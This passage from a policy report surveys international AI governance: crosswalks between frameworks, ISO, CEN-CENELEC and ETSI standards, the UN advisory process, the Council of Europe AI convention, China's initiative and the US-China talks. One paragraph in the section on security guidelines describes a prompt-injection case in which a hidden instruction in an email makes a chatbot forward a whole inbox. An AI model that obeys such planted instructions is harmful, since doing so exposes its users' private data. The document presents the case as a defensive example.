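The second edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* came out in April 2024, at the council's sixth meeting, in Leuven, Belgium. After a public consultation that drew 34 contributions, the experts amended 24 terms and added 13, including "prompt" and "deep fake". Nobody had commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, which the experts took as evidence of an emerging consensus. This is weak evidence, because with so few contributions, many terms may not have interested anyone.

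The concern raised in the consumer paper, that the list would shape European legislation, did not come true for the terms the experts had held back. After the European Parliament had adopted the text of the EU's AI Act, the experts took their definition of "deep fake" from it and based their definition of "training data" on it. They used the OECD's definition of "AI system".

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, quotes the list's definition of accountability in its *Glossary of Terms*. Sharing definitions helps officials understand one another, but it does not commit either government to a policy.

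### The crosswalk with Singapore

Singapore launched AI Verify, a checklist with accompanying test software, in May 2022. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* sets out 11 principles, including transparency, explainability, fairness and human oversight. For each principle, it lists outcomes to aim for, processes to carry out and evidence to keep. A company can assess itself or hire an outside tester. Like NIST's framework, AI Verify is voluntary and has no pass mark.

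On 13 October 2023, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) announced a crosswalk between the two frameworks. IMDA (2023) called it a step towards reducing industry's cost of meeting multiple requirements. NIST had already matched its framework to other texts, such as the OECD's recommendation on AI and the proposed EU AI Act. *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes the Singapore crosswalk as the first that either government had completed jointly with another.

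NIST (2023) published the result as a three-page table, with NIST's 19 categories in the left column and the numbers of the corresponding AI Verify items in the right. The correspondence is loose. For Govern 4, on an organisation's commitment to considering and communicating risk, the table lists six groups of safety items and all nine groups on fairness, among others. The table does not show why an item matches or how closely.

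The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* points out two further limits. The officials did not map AI Verify's technical tests, because NIST's framework has no test software to match them to. And in 2023 AI Verify worked only for supervised learning models, such as those that sort loan applicants into risk groups. It was not designed for generative AI, so the crosswalk was of little help with the frontier models that governments discussed at Bletchley three weeks later.

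#### One requirement in both frameworks

In May 2025, Singapore extended AI Verify to generative AI. The two agencies also produced a new crosswalk that matches AI Verify items to more than 200 suggested actions from NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to the framework (NIST, 2025).

Suppose a bank in Singapore uses a language model to summarise loan applications for its staff. The bank has followed AI Verify, and an American business partner now asks it to follow NIST's framework too. Both frameworks cover whether the bank can explain the model's output.

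In NIST's framework, this falls under a subcategory called Measure 2.9. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, one suggested action is to explain systems with "a variety of methods", such as visualisations. The new crosswalk matches the profile's first action under Measure 2.9 to AI Verify's item 2.2.1. The full text of that item is in IMDA's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. It tells the bank to do two things:

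1. If it chooses a model that is hard to explain, it should record its reasons, the risks and the trade-offs.
2. It should apply explanation techniques, such as counterfactual prompts. Staff could change one detail of an application, such as the applicant's postcode, and see whether the summary changes.

However, for this item AI Verify requests evidence only on the choice of model. The bank could keep a memo on why it chose the model, run a few counterfactual prompts without saving the results, and tick "yes". It would then have little to show a partner who wanted to see how it had explained the model.

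| Task | How much the bank can reuse |
|---|---|
| Recording why it chose the model | All of it, as background for the American partner |
| Running explanation techniques | Most of it, if the bank saved the results |
| Writing up the work | Only part: AI Verify has a form for each process, while NIST arranges the work under its four functions |
| Deciding whether an explanation is good enough | The bank can use one threshold for both, but the partner may want a stricter one |
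| Meeting legal duties to borrowers | None automatically; the bank has to check each country's law |

The last row matters most if the bank also lends in the United States, where the law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. A bank that completes both frameworks could still break that law if its rejection letters are too vague.

The crosswalk saves the bank from searching two long documents for related items, and perhaps from running the same tests twice. The AI Verify Foundation promised somewhat more than this when it said companies could use AI Verify to achieve the desired outcomes of both frameworks. In this example, the bank can do so only if it keeps better records than AI Verify requires.

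#### Japan's version

According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, NIST and Japan's AI Safety Institute matched the terminology of NIST's framework and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, then the concepts in September. This combined the approaches the United States had taken with the EU and Singapore. Starting with terminology was sensible because two items that both mention "safety" may call for different things if the frameworks define the word differently. South Korea followed with a crosswalk to its own guidebook in December 2024.

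### Why a match is not recognition

The Future of Privacy Forum sees the crosswalk as a step toward interoperability, or even the "interchangeable use" of frameworks across borders. Interoperability is a reasonable hope, since the crosswalk makes it easier for a company that follows one framework to understand the other. Interchangeable use would require something closer to mutual recognition.

A crosswalk does not give a regulator a foreign test result or certificate to accept. A company can complete AI Verify by assessing itself, without reaching any minimum score. The resulting report describes what the company has done and does not certify that its system is good enough. NIST does not issue certificates for following its framework either. An American regulator that wanted to accept AI Verify reports would first have to decide what result was sufficient and whom it trusted to check it.

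A regulator would also need legal authority to waive its own requirements. Neither the crosswalk nor the EU–US list of terms gives any regulator that authority or obliges it to accept a match. The gap is wider with the EU because NIST's framework is voluntary and the AI Act is binding. In the United States, a company that keeps a careful register of its system's risks can follow NIST's advice on managing them and stop whenever it likes, unless another law applies. If the AI Act requires the company to have a risk management system, European authorities can check the register and penalise the company for failing to keep one. Even if both sides define "risk" the same way and the company uses the same register for both, it has a duty under the Act only in Europe.

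Mutual recognition would have made little sense as a goal in 2023, because the EU had not finished its law, the United States had no comparable one, and neither NIST nor Singapore had set a pass mark. Matching terms and items was about as much as the agencies could do without new legislation. It also revealed differences that the general term "trustworthy AI" can hide, such as whether robustness includes a system's effects on society.

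### The two efforts in 2025 and 2026

The council seems to have stopped meeting after Leuven. The December 2025 version of Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the council's work on AI terms ends with that meeting, on 5 April 2024. The timeline covers only that policy, so it could omit meetings on other subjects. The US trade representative has archived the December 2022 statement, but American agencies routinely archive old pages after a change of administration. The evidence suggests that the council is dormant rather than formally abolished. Either way, new editions of the list of terms are unlikely, because the experts had prepared each edition for a meeting of ministers.

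The crosswalk has lasted better. NIST and Singapore published the 2025 version four months after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. It probably helped that two technical agencies could do the work without a summit, and that it is hard to object to a voluntary table that saves companies money. By July 2026, the AI Verify Foundation also listed mappings to the Hiroshima code and to an ISO standard on AI management.

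Neither agency appears to have published how many companies use the crosswalk. More than 30 organisations joined a 2025 Singaporean pilot in which specialist firms tested generative AI applications, according to the AI Verify Foundation. The pilot shows interest in testing, but companies can have their products tested without using the crosswalk.

The agencies also have to keep the tables up to date. The 2023 crosswalk refers several times to item 1.2.4 on transparency and to a twelfth heading called "Organisational Considerations". The 2025 edition of AI Verify has neither, so a company that uses it with the 2023 crosswalk will look for items that no longer exist.

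## International technical standards and the joint security guidelines

Two countries that follow the same international technical standard do not need a crosswalk, because they work from the same text. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) describes such standards as more efficient and more durable than crosswalks, but typically much slower to produce.

### From proposal to standard

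Many international AI standards come from SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which send experts from companies, universities and government. China, which is outside the Network of AI safety institutes, is a full member here. A new standard normally goes through these stages:

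1. *Proposal.* Members vote on whether to start, and several of them have to promise experts.
2. *Working draft.* The experts write a first text.
3. *Committee draft.* National bodies comment, and the experts revise the text until no important group keeps up its opposition. Standards bodies call this consensus, although it falls short of unanimity.
4. *Enquiry.* Each participating country has one vote on the full draft. At least two thirds must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against.
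5. *Final vote.* Members vote again if the experts have made technical changes since the enquiry.
6. *Publication.* Members review the standard at least every five years.

The two conditions in the fourth stage allow a minority to block a draft. If 21 countries vote for a draft and nine vote against it, the 70% in favour is enough, but the 30% against is too many, so the draft fails.

An international standard usually takes about three years to go from proposal to publication. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and an upgraded version of it in October. At that pace, a company would release nine or ten models in the time it takes to develop one standard. A standard that specifies how to test one generation of models may therefore be out of date when it is published, which is a reason to write standards about methods and procedures that change more slowly.

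A published standard does not bind anyone by itself. A bank can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract, and legislators can refer to it in a law, as the EU does. A company may also seek certification to reassure customers. A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement encourages governments to use international standards in their own rules. The WTO counts a standard as international only if the body that issued it is open to all WTO members, so a G7 code does not qualify.

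### What a 42001 certificate covers

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 on 18 December 2023, less than seven weeks after the Bletchley summit. Given how long such standards usually take to develop, the experts had almost certainly started work on it before the release of ChatGPT.

The ISO/IEC (2023) standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work with AI. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, so a frontier developer and a school with a chatbot can both seek certification.

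Suppose an auditor visits a company that is about to release a new model. The auditor can check that the company has an AI policy, assesses risks, makes named people responsible for them and corrects its mistakes. According to the company's records, the model gave useful help with a cyberattack in one of every five attempts. A senior manager found this result acceptable under the company's own criteria and approved the release. The auditor may find everything in order, because the standard sets no limit on how much help a model may give. Certificates of this type also usually last three years, with yearly checks, so this one could outlast several models.

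A process standard is still useful. The company in this example had to run a test, record the result and make someone responsible for the decision, and a careless company might have done none of these. NIST considered such standards especially important while there were no agreed measurements on which to base stricter ones.

But participants at Bletchley had called for common safety standards that were "scientifically measurable". This requires a performance standard, which states what result a model has to reach in a specified test. For example, it could allow a model to give usable answers to no more than five of 1,000 dangerous requests, under a fixed set of attacks on its safeguards. NIST's plan, which sorts topics by their readiness for standardisation, shows how much of this was missing in July 2024:

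| What a measurable safety standard needs | NIST's assessment |
|---|---|
| Shared terms | Ready, though existing vocabularies need additions on generative AI and red-teaming |
| Test methods | Partly ready; red-teaming and the best tests for safety risks may need more study |
| Test datasets | Not ready; experts first have to agree what to test and how |
| A limit on acceptable risk | More foundational work needed on how organisations should set one |
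| A procedure for checking compliance | Has to wait for the standard itself |

The research needed to solve this problem was missing in 2023, so a quicker committee would not have solved it. NIST warned that a standard written before the science is ready could be unhelpful or even technically incoherent. The Network's July 2026 guidance helps with the second row but does not supply the limit in the fourth.

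### Late standards for the AI Act

The EU uses standards to fill in the details of its laws. In 2023 the European Commission asked two organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act. The two organizations consist of 34 national standards bodies, according to Euronews (2025), and their joint AI committee is called JTC 21.

These standards matter most for "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The Act requires providers to manage these systems' risks, for instance, but leaves much of the technical detail to the standards. When CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then gain a "presumption of conformity", as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, which means authorities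 presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers. A company can also comply without a standard, but it then has to work out what the law requires and defend its interpretation.

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish the standards by August 2025, but by that spring they expected to need until 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and writes about the committee's work, attributes the delay to the range and complexity of the standards, limited resources, a tight timetable, and the need for agreement in one of Europe's largest and most diverse standards committees. The committee also could not simply adopt ISO's work, which has no counterpart to parts of the Act.

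European bodies have since adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, but JTC 21 has been writing a separate quality management standard, prEN 18286, to support the EU AI Act. A company with a 42001 certificate can probably reuse much of its paperwork, but it cannot assume that the certificate satisfies European law.

In October 2025, the two bodies adopted measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the bodies would publish it without a formal vote and leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned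 that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. For example, a consumer group might point out a flaw during the enquiry, but companies could still gain legal protection by following the uncorrected text.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but industry groups argued that companies could not prepare for them without standards. The Commission had weakened its position by missing a deadline for guidance on high-risk systems. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, asked policymakers to give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves".

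The EU postponed the duties through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the law had entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were originally due to apply. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

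The late standards were a main reason for the postponement, but they did not make it legally necessary, since the duties never depended on them. In 2025 a Commission spokesperson had mentioned temporary alternatives to help companies comply. The EU had one for general-purpose models, whose providers can rely on the code of practice. If CEN and CENELEC meet their target, the Commission and companies will have about a year to review and apply the standards before the first new deadline. None of this gives governments the measurable standard for frontier models they discussed at Bletchley, because the delayed standards mainly concern high-risk uses.

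### The American plan for standards

Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to plan its international work on AI standards, and NIST produced the plan. NIST received 57 comments on its draft, including some from trade associations such as BSA and CTIA, and others from the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture, which both warn of extreme risks. ANSI (2024) coordinated a response from the American standards community.

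The American plan leaves the lead to private organisations, with the federal government as one participant among many, whereas in Europe the Commission requests standards to support a law. The plan favours international standards over national or regional ones. It recommends more research on measurement, translations of important documents, and a "roadshow" at AI conferences, where many researchers know little about standards. Federal agencies would pay for training so that people from poorer countries could take part in setting standards.

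NIST had to report to the president on progress within 180 days. That period ended in late January 2025, just after President Trump had revoked the order. NIST still published an edition of the plan with minor editorial changes that April, under the same title, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025).

The government's aims changed more than the document did. The 2024 plan had said that users should see standards as neutral and favouring no nation. When the Commerce Department turned its AI safety institute into CAISI in June 2025, it instructed the new centre to oppose burdensome foreign regulation and help secure American dominance in international AI standards. The administration also closed the US Agency for International Development, one of the agencies NIST had expected to support participants from poorer countries.

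The United States remained involved in standards work. ANSI runs the secretariat of SC 42, and American companies can send experts regardless of the White House's position on international agreements. The administration rejects global governance of AI, but it can accept voluntary standards from private bodies more easily than a treaty or a new UN institution.

### The security guidelines of November 2023

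Cyber agencies moved faster. On 27 November 2023, less than four weeks after the Bletchley summit, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) launched joint AI security guidelines that it had developed with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* lists agencies from 18 countries: the G7 members, Australia, Chile, Czechia, Estonia, Israel, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore and South Korea. China and India are not on the list. CISA (2023) counts 23 organisations, because some countries had more than one.

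The guidelines are aimed mainly at companies that build products on a model, whether they host it themselves or reach it over the internet. NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* divides the work into four stages:

| Stage | Main advice |
|---|---|
| Design | Train staff to recognise threats; work out how someone might attack the system; check that AI suits the task; restrict what the system can do on its own |
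| Development | Check suppliers; keep track of models, data and prompts, and be able to restore a safe version; document the sources of training data |
| Deployment | Protect the model from theft and tampering; plan for incidents; release only after security tests such as red-teaming; make the safest settings the default |
| Operation and maintenance | Monitor inputs and outputs; test major updates as if they were new versions; share lessons with others |

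Suppose a company connects a chatbot to its staff's email. An attacker sends a message with a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, and the chatbot does so. Under the guidelines, the company should have considered this attack at the design stage and limited what the chatbot could send without a person's approval. It should also have tested the product with messages like this before launch, and kept logs that would reveal an attempt. If the company sells the product, it should take responsibility for its customers' security, since they usually can't inspect the model.

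The agencies could agree quickly because much of the advice was not new. They based it closely on existing British and American guidance for software, and on "secure by design" principles that several of them had already issued together. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) described the result, fairly, as a "curious collection of common sense suggestions".

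The agencies also did not have to settle any political questions, because governments that disagree about bias or free speech can still agree that a company should prevent the theft of its model. The guidelines leave safety and fairness tests out of scope, so the agencies did not have to define an unacceptable capability. The guidelines are also not binding, so an agency could endorse them without changing its country's laws.

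### From guidance to a European standard

Britain then spent two years turning this kind of advice into a formal standard. In the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, it proposed to write a voluntary code first and use it as the basis for a global technical standard. The main steps were:

- Summer 2024: the government consults on a draft code.
- 31 January 2025: it publishes the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) with a guide to applying it, and announces that it will submit both to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI).
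- 15 April 2025: ETSI completes a technical specification based on the code, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).
- September 2025: ETSI produces a draft European standard from the specification.
- December 2025: ETSI publishes the finished standard, EN 304 223.

The specification came out less than eleven weeks after the code because the committee started with a text the government had already put out for consultation. To upgrade the specification to a European standard, ETSI needed a public enquiry and a weighted vote of national bodies. The standard still came out only 25 months after the guidelines.

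ETSI's standard contains 13 principles. It keeps the guidelines' four stages, slightly renamed, and adds a fifth for the end of a system's life. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes it as the first global standard with minimum security requirements for the whole life of an AI system. ETSI has matched the requirements to the AI Act, to NIST's work on AI and cybersecurity, and to Singapore's security guidelines. It also offers worked examples, such as a hospital chatbot and a fraud detection system.

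The ETSI standard has less legal force than its title suggests. ETSI presents it as supporting the Act's cybersecurity requirements, but its entry in the Estonian catalogue lists no associated directive or regulation. Unless the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, following it gives a company no presumption of conformity, though buyers can still require it in contracts.

The standard is also narrow in scope, because the British government had limited the project to attacks on AI systems. It excluded AI safety and attacks that people carry out with AI, which together cover most of the dangers that governments discussed at Bletchley. For example, a company could fully protect a model against theft and tampering, and its customers could still use it to write malware.

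In their October 2026 partnership, Britain and Canada agreed to identify priorities for common international standards on AI security. Their agencies can build on the ETSI text, but they have no comparable text on dangerous capabilities.

### Who shapes the standards

Critics of standards bodies fear that large companies write the rules for their own products. Even if membership is open, an expert needs months of paid time to follow a draft through every meeting. A large company can afford this more easily than a charity or a university department, and it can argue for requirements that it already meets. In a case before the European Ombudsman, a complainant preparing a report on AI standards had asked the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and about the range of experts in JTC 21.

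CEN and CENELEC reply to critics that JTC 21 has had the widest participation of any European work on AI standards, including small firms, academics and non-governmental organisations. Even if so, a few participants with enough time may write most of the text. Cost is another barrier, because ISO and IEC sell their standards. A small charity has to pay to read ISO/IEC 42001, whereas anyone can download ETSI's standards for free.

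Large states have advantages too. At ISO, Luxembourg's vote counts as much as China's, but a country that supplies more experts has more influence over the draft before the vote. ETSI weights votes on European standards by country.

The EU has tried to limit outside influence by giving national standards bodies the exclusive power to accept the Commission's requests and adopt the resulting standards. This affects ETSI most, since its members include companies from more than 60 countries. *In Support of Market-Driven Standards*, a paper from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, objects that the reform turns one European debate into 30 national ones, to the disadvantage of small companies. The objection is a good one, because a multinational can send people to many national committees, while a small company may struggle to follow even one.

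NIST argues for open, consensus-based work on standards because most organisations adopt standards voluntarily and will ignore one they find unworkable or biased towards a competitor. Participants at Bletchley also supported standards bodies that are open, transparent and based on consensus. The UK government named ISO, IEC, the engineers' association IEEE and the UN's telecommunications agency as examples.

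Companies also contributed to the faster alternative, the cyber agencies' 2023 guidelines. Of the 17 organisations that the agencies thanked for contributing, 11 were companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The rest were universities and research institutes, and none was a consumer group or trade union. An open committee at least gives such groups a formal chance to object, which is a good reason to keep the enquiry and take its comments seriously even when a standard is late.

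Government institutes have good reason to keep the questions in tests for dangerous capabilities secret, so an open standard cannot include them. A committee could still standardise how to choose, run and score such tests. Companies and foreign governments would then have to trust the institutes' questions without seeing them.

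## Forums with a wider or different membership

The G7, the Bletchley testing plan and the Network of institutes consist mostly of rich democracies. China and most developing countries belong to none of them. In 2023 these governments had other places to discuss AI. The United Nations appointed an advisory body, China announced its own initiative, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed to hold talks. The Council of Europe was also negotiating a treaty, the only binding text among that year's international efforts on AI.

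### The United Nations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. They included Yi Zeng and Marietje Schaake, who each chaired a roundtable at Bletchley.

In their interim report of December 2023, the members listed tasks an international institution might take on, from assessing the science to enforcing rules, and expected those later in the list to be harder to agree on. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), counted how many countries had taken part in seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration. The G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries, about 61% of the UN's membership and mostly in the developing world, had joined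 none.

The advisory body recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on standards, a network for training officials and researchers, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office at the UN. It also considered an agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but did not think governments should create one yet.

In August 2025, the General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue. The panel's 40 scientists may inform policy but not prescribe it, and neither body deals with military AI. In its first report, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (IISD, 2026). The scientists presented the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

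The dialogue covered access to AI technology, which the G7 code and the joint tests leave out. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), participants discussed the risks of a widening gap separating the United States and China, which have most of the advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities, from everyone else. A government without a large data centre has little use for a code of conduct for frontier developers, but may badly want access to computing power.

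The dialogue took place in the same week as the AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society, as Digital Watch's *Why Geneva's AI week matters more than a single summit* explains. Holding the events together saves poor countries the cost of separate trips, although a delegation of two can hardly follow all three at once.

On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, according to the Associated Press. The Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, which the General Assembly cannot do on a subject like this, but the United States and China can each veto those decisions.

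#### Why universal texts stay general

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States proposed one in March on safe and trustworthy AI, and China proposed one in July on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. Each government could support the other's text because neither resolution sets a test or threshold, or requires anyone to open a model to inspection.

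A more detailed text would give each government more to object to. A draft might, for example, require tests for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The United States might refuse any binding threshold, China might ask who would see the results, and a country with no AI developers might want help with testing before agreeing to anything.

Even people who want a treaty disagree on how much computation used in training should trigger regulation. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold range.

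The UN can adopt a resolution against a country's wishes, but the resolution is of limited use if most frontier developers are based there. When countries discussed AI at the UN in September 2025, most called for cooperation and only the United States pushed back, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance", as he did again in New Delhi five months later. CSIS interpreted this as scepticism about voluntary compacts too. China sided with developing countries and argued that every nation should have a seat at the table.

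The AI summits have become more like the UN. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the summits have grown in scale and participation since the Paris summit. The texts they produce have also become more general.

### The Council of Europe's convention

All 46 Council of Europe member states took part in drafting its AI convention, along with the EU, five observers (Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and the United States) and six other countries (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay). Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally-binding AI safety treaty* adds that 68 representatives of civil society, universities, companies and other international organisations were closely involved. No African government took part in the drafting, and neither did China or India.

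The Council of Europe (2024) opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Governments that join the treaty promise that activities throughout the life of an AI system will respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For instance, they must protect privacy and equality and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights.

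The convention addresses frontier risk only indirectly. It largely exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. It would therefore mostly not cover a developer that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in-house. It also does not require governments to test frontier models before release.

#### Companies and national security

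The negotiators disagreed mainly over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States wanted it to cover public bodies and let each country decide whether to include companies. The European Commission wanted it to cover companies as well. Campaign groups sided with the Commission on this point and warned that a treaty on AI would mean little if it left out the firms that build most of it.

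Under the compromise, the full obligations apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each government must address the risks, but can either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice.

Three parties had made such declarations by October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private companies. The EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them.

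Suppose a town council and a private employer use the same software to sort job applications, and it marks down applicants from a minority. The council is covered in Norway, the EU and Ukraine. The employer is covered in Norway, and in the EU to the extent that the AI Act and other European laws apply. In Ukraine, whether the employer is covered depends on measures that the government has yet to specify.

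Governments also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although these activities must still respect international law, including human rights. The convention excludes national defence altogether. Campaigners objected that the security exemption could cover some of the most intrusive uses of AI, such as mass surveillance. Their concern was reasonable, because a government usually decides for itself what its security requires. But several of the negotiating governments, which run the intelligence services concerned, would probably not have signed without the exemption.

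#### A treaty that binds nobody yet

The Council of Europe's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, called the convention "an open treaty with a potentially global reach" and hoped that ratifications would follow quickly, as JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) reports. Ratifications have not followed quickly. In late October 2026, Overheid.nl lists the EU and 20 states as signatories, including five states from outside the Council of Europe (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). Albania was the latest to sign, in June 2026.

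Only the EU has ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, the treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states. The treaty will then enter into force after a waiting period of at least three months. Until then, a signatory's only real duty is not to undermine the treaty's purpose.

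The United States signed the treaty under President Biden, and the Trump administration is unlikely to ratify it. Britain, also among the first to sign, has not ratified it either. For now, the treaty adds little to what the AI Act already requires of companies in the EU.

### China's initiative

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum in Beijing for countries in his Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The day before, the United States had tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

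The initiative has much in common with the Bletchley Declaration, which China joined two weeks later. Both support risk-based approaches and testing, and the Chinese text adds that AI should always remain under human control. But the initiative also says every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It opposes both "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. China wants developing countries to have more say and supports UN talks on an international institution for AI.

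The offer was appealing to governments outside the G7. It also suited Beijing, because the United States would have to lift its chip controls to comply. The two motives are compatible, and a developing country that cannot buy advanced chips or afford the best models may not care much which is stronger.

China has since given the initiative a more institutional form. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai. In June 2026, while presenting a white paper on global governance, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China was stepping up preparations for it, according to The AI Track's *G7 AI Talks Put U.S. Model Access and China in Focus* (2026). That same month, G7 leaders discussed which "trusted partners" should have access to American models. ccstartup's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) points out that the G7 had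 not consulted developing countries about that scheme, and argues that they now have a clear choice.

China has done less in these forums on safety than on access. It offers training, technology and a say in decisions, but its initiative sets no common test and does not require Chinese developers to show their models to anyone abroad. In this respect, the initiative is no more demanding than the Bletchley Declaration.

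### The US–China talks

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California on 15 November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. The main events since then are:

- 14 May 2024: officials meet in Geneva. They publish no joint statement and announce no further round.
- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi agree in Peru that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 13–15 May 2026: President Trump visits China. Beijing afterwards confirms a formal dialogue on AI.
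- September 2026: the two sides hold their first AI dialogue under the new arrangement, during trade talks in the United States.
- 25 September 2026: at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, they announce regular exchanges and a channel for reporting AI incidents.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.
- 27 November 2026: the date set for the next round.

At Geneva in 2024, the Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and raised China's misuse of it. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governance. The nuclear agreement six months later was the only concrete result of the Biden period. It was a short statement of principle with no means of verification, but the two governments had not made such a statement together before.

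Unofficial contacts continued between official meetings. Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have met for years to discuss AI and national security. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says that "mutual interest, not mutual trust" has sustained those meetings, because both governments recognise that AI could increase the risk of unintended escalation.

The same interest revived the official talks. According to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), both governments worried in May that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI. Fudan University (2026) thought that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising and that Trump's visit had led to a more pragmatic approach to AI.

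#### Agreement in September

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts from September side by side. They are nearly identical, and the clearest difference is in the name of the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it.

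Trade officials are in charge this time. China's commerce ministry said the first round took place under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Both have direct access to their presidents, which should help them get decisions made. But a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the safety talks, and the current trade truce lasts only until January 2027.

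Washington's aims are fairly specific. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. The first aim is close to what the Bletchley testing group set out to do without China. It is unclear how far the Americans can take it, since they do not publish their own evaluation framework.

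Beijing treats the dialogue as one channel among several. A foreign ministry spokesperson, asked whether it was a sufficient framework for global governance, said that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China also wants relief from American chip controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected.

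#### The incident channel

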